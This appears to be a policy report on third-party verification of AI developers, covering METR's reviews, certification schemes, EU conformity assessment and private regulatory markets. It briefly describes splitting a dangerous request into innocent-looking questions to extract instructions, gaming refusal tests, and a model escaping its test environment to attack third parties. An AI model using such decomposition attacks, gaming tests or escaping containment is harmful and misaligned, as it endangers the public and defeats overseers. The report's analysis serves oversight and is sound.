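The longest of these reviews took place at Anthropic and concerned the pace of research. If AI greatly speeds up a developer's research, dangerous capabilities could arrive before the developer or anyone else has prepared for them. Outsiders can see the models a company releases, but not how it made them or how much of the work AI did.

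The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

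It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

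The figure depends a good deal on analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this guess substantially uncertain too.

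Readers cannot narrow the range themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's stated reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic had doubled its pace would be valuable to every competitor, and publishing it could worsen the risk under review. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material needed to be removed.

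METR had negotiated one safeguard, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the table does not let other experts examine the redacted material, which they might have interpreted differently. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to read it.

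On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The disagreement was about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had read, put the central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator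 implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was arguably true, and a compliance auditor might have passed it. But it conveyed more confidence than the company had in private on a point that mattered to a threshold. This is the clearest example so far of an outside review revealing something a developer had left out of its public account. METR could compare the public and private versions only because Anthropic had shared the private one.

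### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has made talking to them look riskier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied in an open letter that they had mishandled sensitive information.

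OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate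 interests. The three also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI may be right that the researchers broke a reasonable rule, since a company needs to control who can share its valuable secrets. Even if it is, the letter's warning that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak" could also be correct. An employee who has just seen three people lose their jobs, and who is unsure what an evaluator is allowed to hear, has good reason to say as little as possible. An evaluator would have trouble detecting this, because an interview with a cautious employee looks much like an interview with one who has nothing to report.

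### Evaluators other than METR

METR led or carried out every review described above, so its methods and its relationships with developers have shaped much of this evidence. Anthropic has begun to bring in other evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and says the company is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. The announcement describes working arrangements but reports no findings by either evaluator.

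Accenture has announced a larger commitment. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits commercially if they continue to trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

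METR itself now has more access at Anthropic. Six of its employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko in September that a developer which reserves that power in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, given what METR published in November under such terms. But Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, which better access would not provide. Chiodo would go further and have an audit team match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they do not understand. By that standard, six people can cover only a small part of Anthropic.

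## What does a safety certificate prove?

METR's reviews took weeks of expert work, and readers still had to weigh the findings for themselves. A certificate is much easier to use, since a customer can find out in minutes whether a supplier holds one. Its value depends on what the standard requires and how thoroughly the certifier checked.

### The chain behind a certificate

A standards body writes the standard. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A company that wants a certificate then applies to a certification body.

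Each EU country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses certifiers and continues to monitor them, according to Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). All four work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. The accreditation body checks whether a certifier is competent and impartial, but does not repeat the certifier's work on each applicant. Unaccredited firms can sell certificates too, so a careful buyer checks for accreditation as well as a certificate.

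Certificates differ in what they cover. A product certificate, such as the Underwriters Laboratories mark on an electrical appliance, covers a particular design, usually after tests. A management-system certificate means that an organisation has certain procedures and follows them. A certificate for a person, such as an auditor, shows that the person has demonstrated a skill, but does not cover the systems their employer builds.

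Accreditation follows the same divisions, with ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not by itself show that a certifier can assess a technical system.

For a management system, the certifier normally reads the company's documents first, then visits to interview staff and sample records. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year and a fuller examination before renewal. If the company has stopped following its procedures, the certifier can demand corrections and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company doesn't make them.

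### ISO/IEC 42001 and a model that gives dangerous help

ISO describes the standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an "AI management system", for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The company has to assess its risks, decide what to do about them, assign responsibility, keep records, audit itself and correct its mistakes. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for the certifiers, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. Neither standard sets a maximum rate at which a model may give harmful answers, and a certifier can certify a company without running its model.

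Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for biology laboratories and holds this certificate. In March the certifier samples its records. They show that a named manager was responsible for the risk that the assistant would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. Before release, testers tried 500 dangerous requests, and the assistant refused 490. The manager reviewed the ten failures, judged the remaining risk acceptable and signed the release form. This followed the company's procedure, and the certifier finds nothing wrong.

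A safety certificate can accurately show that a company had a safety procedure and followed it, even if the company's model is dangerous. Suppose the company chooses both the test and the level of risk it will accept, and the testers try only single requests. After the company receives the certificate, a user splits a dangerous request into a dozen innocent-looking questions, and the model supplies working instructions.

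The company's response matters more to the certifier than the incident itself. If the company records the failure, finds the cause and adds multi-step attacks to its tests, it can keep the certificate. If staff received complaints and recorded none of them, the certifier should treat this as a breach of the standard. A customer should also read the certificate's scope, since it may cover only one division of the company.

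### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to addressing what most customers want to know, which is how the system behaves. It covers AI agents, systems that use software tools to act on someone's behalf. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout is a research fellow, launched it in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls, covering risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read.

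AIUC tests the agent by attacking it every quarter, while a separate audit firm examines documents and other evidence once a year. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs used the certificate to qualify for insurance on its agents, and certification required more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*.

The scheme still has gaps. Zeltser notes that vendors can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. If the vendor submits a customer-service agent that can only read orders, the certificate would be little evidence about a version that can also issue refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

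A harder problem is that AIUC controls so many steps of the process. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, AIUC's staff also help applicants fix weaknesses before AIUC tests them. ISO's rules bar management-system certifiers from offering clients that kind of consultancy, because they would be judging their own advice.

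AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit the company directly, which gives it a reason to be strict. That argument would be stronger if AIUC bore most of those losses, but according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business and does not carry the full underwriting risk. (Mindgard sells its own AI security products.) AIUC could still lose its partner after a run of bad claims, but that is a weaker and slower penalty than paying the claims. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it.

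### What the European Union requires

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must complete a conformity assessment before selling a "high-risk" AI system, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The high-risk category covers sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The European Commission enforces separate rules for general-purpose models.

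Many of these assessments involve no outsider. Under *Article 43*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, providers of systems for employment, education, critical infrastructure and several other listed uses assess their own systems. In the procedure described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process. Jacobs and colleagues add that the procedure includes no later surveillance of the quality system.

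Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are subject to a stricter rule. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. For AI in regulated products, the existing product law determines the procedure. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

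European standards organisations write harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical detail. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The AI standards were late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations responsible for most of them, decided that a draft could skip the final vote if its public enquiry had a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary. When a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry wait for the next version, so a standard can take effect with known faults. The standard for quality management, EN 18286, became usable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory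 purposes*.

These delays helped persuade the EU to postpone the rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates. Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Notified bodies that already assess those products can for now also assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

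Under *Annex VII* of the EU AI Act, a notified body first examines the provider's quality system and technical file, and it can inspect the training and test data where relevant. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking. This access is much more limited than the white-box access that Brundage and colleagues want for their higher assurance levels. After approval, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again during those audits.

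For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus also changed what assessors examine. Under the original Act, some products could pass without anyone auditing the provider's quality system. The Commission's first proposal would have fixed this, but Jacobs and colleagues warned that it would also have let some products pass on an audit of the organisation alone, with no test of the AI. They argue that assessors need to audit the organisation and test the system. An audit of the organisation does not show whether the system works, and a single inspection cannot settle how the system will behave if it keeps learning or if nobody can fully explain it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text, requires the quality-system assessment and keeps the notified bodies' testing powers.

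| Scheme | Main object of the check | Does an outsider test behaviour? | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures, responsibilities and records | Not required | Surveillance visit at least once a year |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's behaviour under attack, and evidence of controls | Yes, AIUC does | Tests every quarter, audit every year |
| EU self-assessment | The provider's own quality system, documents and development process | No | No outside surveillance of the quality system; new assessment after a substantial change |
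| EU notified body | Quality system and technical documents | Only if the provider's own tests fall short | Periodic audits, with optional tests |

### How a certified manufacturer hid a fraud

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, shows what can go wrong when a certifier concentrates on the quality system. PIP commissioned the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body (Taylor Wessing, 2017). In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

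Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. TÜV's job was to audit the quality system, and a company can keep that system in order on paper while buying the wrong material. Notified bodies could make surprise visits at the time but did not do so routinely, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. Manufacturers therefore usually had time to conceal violations before an inspection.

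The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the certifier's duties in February 2017. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. Once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. This duty does little to stop a competent fraud, which leaves no such evidence where the certifier normally looks. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

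Before the 2017 ruling, National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that a French court had held TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, but that German courts had rejected such claims. A French appeal court then sided with TÜV, but the litigation continued, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

The PIP scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, a notified body that audits a manufacturer's quality system must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced visits, and it leaves further tests to the notified body's discretion.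 A provider that documented one model and sold another could exploit these gaps much as PIP did. AI inside a medical device is better protected against this because the device rules also apply to it.

### Why buyers still want certificates

Certificates remain popular partly because checking every supplier from scratch is expensive. If 200 hospitals each spend $10,000 examining the same AI product, they spend $2 million in total, mostly on asking the same questions. One $100,000 certification could cover those questions for all of them, and each hospital could use its own budget to study how the product would work on its wards. A common standard also makes suppliers easier to compare, since each has to answer the same questions in the same terms.

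Certifiers' repeat visits are also valuable. Many of the reviews of AI developers described earlier took place because a company invited someone in, and it could decline to do so again. A certified company has to let the certifier return or give up the certificate. Customers can write contracts that require a supplier to stay certified and report any suspension, and a buyer can enforce such a clause without AI expertise. Trout sees certificates as a way for young AI vendors to win over wary business customers, but also says outside verification could turn into box-ticking.

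Customers and courts can also rely too heavily on a certificate. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that CE marking, the label showing that a product meets EU requirements, does not protect them from product liability claims. Some American proposals would instead give certified developers legal protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

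A simple comparison of certified and uncertified AI companies cannot show whether certification makes them safer, because careful companies are more likely to apply and to pass. Suppose there are 100 careful companies, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, and 100 careless ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. If 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones get certificates, the average risk is 3.6 per cent among certified companies and 8.4 per cent among the rest, even if certification did not change how any company behaved.

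A buyer could still use the certificate in this example to pick a safer supplier. But a government that made all 200 companies get certified would see no improvement, because the average risk would stay at 6 per cent. To measure the effect of certification itself, researchers would need to follow companies from before they were certified and compare them with similar companies that applied later. AI certification schemes are too new to provide much of this data. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 only in December 2023, and serious incidents are so rare that a few years of data from a few hundred companies might not be enough to show whether certification reduces risk.

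## How can a government delegate verification, and what must it keep?

Outside the EU's rules, most of the audits, reviews and certificates described so far were voluntary. A government can make checks compulsory, or reward companies that accept them, without employing all the checkers. It can license private bodies to do the work and supervise them. Proposals differ on how much a government can safely delegate.

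### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government decides what results companies must achieve and licenses several private regulators to make sure they do. Every company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield first applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in a longer paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

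The proposal responds to two problems, which Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a general aim, such as "models must not help terrorists", into precise requirements, and cannot revise those requirements as fast as the technology changes. Hadfield and Clark argue that hiring more engineers into government would not be enough, because agencies are not set up to take the financial risks that invention requires. A private regulator could raise capital, recruit people who have built AI systems and profit from finding a better way to supervise those systems. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely.

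A democratic deficit arises when governments leave the details to industry standards bodies. Engineers can decide how to stop a steamboat's boiler from exploding because everyone wants that result, but they have no special authority to decide when a hiring algorithm treats people fairly. The public may not even be able to read the resulting standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI, under a licence that forbade sharing them. In a regulatory market, public officials would decide which outcomes are acceptable, and private regulators would work out how to achieve them.

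Competition is supposed to keep costs down and encourage new methods. The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency, but not on how much safety they deliver, because each would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government to keep its licence. The design depends on officials being able to tell which regulators meet this condition, because otherwise the cheapest regulator may be the one that checks least.

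Hadfield and Clark give the example of a government that wants to stop people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It sets a date by which every frontier developer must have hired a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff try to make models misbehave. A government expert group decides which companies to license. At first it applies a general principle, that a company's work should justify high confidence that a model would withstand the best available attempts to extract help with certain toxins. The group judges what "high confidence" means, re-examines the companies often, and adds more specific measures as it learns.

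A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. A developer might then satisfy three governments through one set of tests, while each government kept its own requirements and the right to reject a regulator whose methods it did not trust. Hadfield and Clark consider this more realistic than getting the United States and China to agree on common standards.

### An opt-in version

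*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission licenses private bodies that write their own safety and security standards. A developer can choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which then audits it every year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour that prevents people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model from suing it in tort, the branch of law that deals with compensation for wrongful injury.

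The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it leaves consumer protection and civil rights laws in place. It also excludes harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes its test environment and attacks third parties, so a certificate of this kind would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

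Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification and hopes to become a licensed verifier itself. Fathom calls such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets outcome-based standards and competing IVOs test whether AI systems meet them. Under Ball's plan, by contrast, the certifying bodies write the standards and the commission mainly judges whether those bodies are competent. Fathom has also moved away from a purely voluntary scheme, at least for the most serious risks.

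### Designing the licence

Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. This division makes sense because a voluntary scheme could miss the one careless developer that causes a catastrophe. Ball's main argument for a voluntary scheme is that developers could choose between it and the existing legal system, which would test whether private governance is worth having. But their choices would show what suits developers, and the public might prefer something else. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally than compulsory, which removes one of the original reasons for using private regulators where the risks are greatest.

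The government then has to choose between detailed rules and broad outcomes. China has issued detailed rules for generative AI. Hadfield and Clark describe a standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of acceptable ones. A verifier can check this in an afternoon, but a developer can train its model to pass the test. An outcome such as "the model does not significantly help terrorists" is closer to what the public wants and harder to satisfy with a trick, but it is also much harder to measure. OpenAI has proposed that a federal agency set only the method of auditing. Fathom objects that this would specify how to measure safety without deciding how much safety is enough.

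Deciding who may hold a licence is difficult because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the verifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff from industry. An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, was much looser. It required the state's attorney general to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry, but set no threshold and had verifiers audit their own independence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Business groups, by contrast, objected that keeping industry out would produce standards nobody could apply.

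A licence also needs to guarantee verifiers access. Fathom wants IVOs to test models with their own tools, rather than confirm that a company's paperwork is accurate. If each verifier must negotiate its own access, a developer can avoid the one that asks for the most. A legal minimum that covers unreleased models, internal test results and staff interviews would prevent verifiers from competing by asking to see less.

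Who receives the results affects what happens after a bad finding. A report that goes only to the developer's board leaves the decision with people who may want to release the model. The early version of SB 813 required verifiers to send a yearly report of aggregated information to the legislature and the attorney general. That could help officials spot trends, but it would arrive too late to stop a particular release. A verifier that finds an urgent danger needs a way to report it directly to an official who can act on it, and legal protection if the developer claims that the disclosure broke a contract.

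### Revoking a licence and stopping a release

Ball proposes to deter lax verification by penalising developers as well as verifiers. If the government revokes a verifier's licence for negligence, every developer that the verifier certified loses its safe harbour. Suppose developers A and B both choose the most lenient verifier, and the government revokes its licence for negligence after B's model causes a disaster. A loses its safe harbour too, so it has a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients.

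The same feature could make officials reluctant to use the power. Suppose there are six frontier developers and three verifiers, each with two clients. Revoking one verifier's licence would remove legal protection from a third of the industry. Under a compulsory scheme, it would leave two developers without the verifier the law requires. Those developers would lobby hard against the decision, and the remaining verifiers might not have enough staff to accept them as clients. Hadfield and Clark want governments to be able to suspend a licence or attach conditions to it, and to make switching verifiers easy enough that the threat of revocation is believable.

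The grounds for revoking a verifier's licence also matter. The March 2025 version of SB 813 allowed revocation when a certified model caused significant harm, when new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, or when the verifier lost its independence, misled the state about its plan or systematically ignored it. Opponents objected that the qualifying words would let a verifier mislead the state slightly, or break its plan occasionally, and keep its licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also noted that the bill did not explain how the attorney general would discover these problems, apart from reading the verifier's own reports.

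Withdrawing a certificate does not necessarily stop a developer from releasing a model. Fathom compares three proposals from the summer of 2026. Under a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, a verifier would notify state and federal attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. Anthropic went further, proposing that the government be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI's plan would give the government an advisory role.

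A court can protect a developer from a verifier's mistake, but judges need time and evidence, and a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. One compromise would let officials order a short pause without a judge's approval but require that approval to extend it. A private verifier should probably not have this power, because it may have a commercial interest in the result and voters cannot remove it.

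### The argument over safe harbours

Ball's case for legal protection starts from the problems with leaving AI safety to lawsuits. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first standards, one unusual case at a time. Plaintiffs would tend to sue the company with the most money, even if a customer was more to blame. Much of the money would also never reach victims, who receive only about half of what is paid in US tort cases, according to estimates Ball cites.

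Telephone and electricity companies are not normally liable for crimes their customers commit, and Ball argues that AI models are a similarly basic technology. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything they later did, nobody would sell the water for long.

Ball partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Many companies with this kind of protection work in some of the most heavily regulated industries in America, where regulators can usually compel them to follow rules. A developer in Ball's scheme could leave whenever certification became inconvenient and lose only its legal protection.

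Supporters of a safe harbour think this protection would attract developers and that certifiers would hold them to a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed SB 813 also argued that independent experts could update standards faster than agencies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that outside evaluation was a good aim but thought certification might attract developers even without legal protection, because customers and government buyers would trust a certified company more.

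Its main objection was that protection removes the reason to reduce risks that a certificate does not cover. Suppose a certifier tests a model for help with weapons and hacking, and the developer later discovers that criminals could use it for a new kind of fraud. Without a safe harbour, a $20 million filter would save the company an expected $50 million in damages. A safe harbour would remove its liability for those damages, so the filter would only cost it money. The company might still build the filter to protect its reputation, or because ignoring a known danger could count as gross negligence. But the gross negligence exception also gives it a reason not to look closely for new dangers.

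The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who has argued for using tort law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, makes a similar objection. Lawyers for injured consumers argue that a developer can already cite its compliance with good standards in court to show that it took reasonable care, and that victims should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards are poor. Ball would answer that developers cannot know in advance what a jury will accept, and that this uncertainty could slow the industry.

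The early version of SB 813 went further than Ball's plan. It protected the developers of a certified model, and the businesses and people using it, against claims for injury or property damage unless their misconduct was intentional. The Senate committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the software developer or the company running the cars.

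After these criticisms, the bill's author agreed to replace the protection with a "rebuttable presumption". A court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care, but an injured person could present evidence that it had not. In the fraud example, if this halved what the company expected to pay, the $20 million filter would still save it $25 million, so the company would still have enough reason to build it, though less than under ordinary law. Ball had suggested a similar presumption as one option. Another was to limit the full safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. He warned that weaker protection might persuade fewer developers to join.

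Any safe harbour attracts developers most when they expect to lose many lawsuits, which is also when victims give up the most. A compensation fund could reduce this conflict between developers' and victims' interests. Ball notes that the US scheme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85 per cent of its money to victims, but his own outline includes no fund for people harmed by AI. Without one, a rebuttable presumption seems better than immunity, because it rewards careful developers and still lets a victim show that a certified company was careless.

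### Can a government supervise experts it does not have?

Officials must understand AI well enough to tell a good private regulator from a bad one, but if they do, they may also understand it well enough to regulate developers directly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported similar doubts about the attorney general's office, which is not a technical agency but would have had to assess technical plans.

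Hadfield and Clark reply that supervising a few private regulators is easier than supervising a whole industry. A government might oversee "five or ten regulators" instead of 1,000 companies, and would get information from several sources, including regulators eager to expose a rival that cheats. This argument is good for AI in hiring or banking but much weaker for frontier AI. California's law covers so few large developers that the government might have to supervise nearly as many verifiers as companies. Hadfield and Clark also say that competing regulators would struggle to survive in a market with only two or three developers.

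For frontier AI, checking a verifier's method takes a government less work than running every test itself. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, each release needs 500 tests, and three verifiers share the 12,000 tests. An agency could rerun 100 tests from each verifier, or 300 in all. It could also give each verifier two models with a hidden dangerous capability and see whether the verifier finds it. Hadfield and Clark suggest similar checks in other fields, such as attacking drone software that a private regulator has approved.

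This would save labour, but the government would still need skilled people. Hiding a capability well enough to challenge a professional tester, or noticing that a whole set of tests measures the wrong things, takes as much skill as designing the tests. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more in-house technical experts and reliable funding for oversight. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator left much of the plane's safety certification to Boeing, and two of the planes later crashed. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that oversight was inadequate.

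For catastrophic AI risk, the government has to judge a verifier's methods, which requires much more expertise than counting accidents among its clients. Waiting for accidents would take too long. Suppose a frontier developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a good verifier and a 3 in 1,000 chance under a poor one. If six developers all used the good verifier for ten years, there would be a 94 per cent chance of no catastrophe. With the poor verifier, the chance would still be 84 per cent. The government would therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about which verifier it had licensed. For car accidents or banking fraud, it could compare results within months.

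### Who answers to the public?

A coalition of California civil society groups opposed SB 813 partly because it would "privatize government regulatory authority" over an important part of the economy. The groups thought lawmakers should regulate AI developers directly, as they do makers of other dangerous products. At a minimum, the groups wanted the law to define acceptable risk and independence more clearly before private bodies made decisions based on those terms.

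A regulatory market is supposed to meet this objection by leaving the goals to government, but in practice goals and methods are hard to separate. In Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons example, elected officials might approve the general principle, but an expert group would decide how much confidence counts as "high" and the red-teaming companies would choose which attacks to try. Those decisions largely determine which models reach the public. Freedom of information laws generally cover government agencies, not private companies, so citizens could find it harder to learn how a verifier reached its decision. A licence could require verifiers to publish their methods, explain their decisions and hear appeals.

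The US Constitution also limits what the government can delegate to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working conditions for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. In 2022, a federal appeals court applied the same distinction when it ruled against a horse racing law because a private authority wrote the safety rules and the Federal Trade Commission had no power to modify them. Congress then gave the commission that power, and another appeals court upheld the amended law.

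A federal scheme for AI would therefore be safer in court if an agency could change verifiers' standards and review their decisions. An early version of SB 813 instead forbade the attorney general to modify a verifier's plan. State constitutions have their own rules on delegation, so the federal cases would not have settled whether that bill was valid, but they show the risk of copying it in Congress. Ball's scheme is probably less vulnerable to a challenge because developers volunteer for it, although the people who would lose their right to sue would not have agreed to it.

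The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more concerned about schemes that look rigorous but change little. It points to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT's AI governance team thinks effective assessment needs clear goals, a suitable mix of methods, specific metrics and funding for independent oversight (Bogen 2025, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*). Methods range from open-ended searches for any fault to narrow measurements of a single quality, and from internal reviews to hostile outside audits. No single method is enough, because insiders usually get more access but outsiders have more credibility. By this standard, a government that licensed verifiers to run one approved set of tests would miss most of what assessment requires, even if every verifier were honest.

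### What only a government can supply

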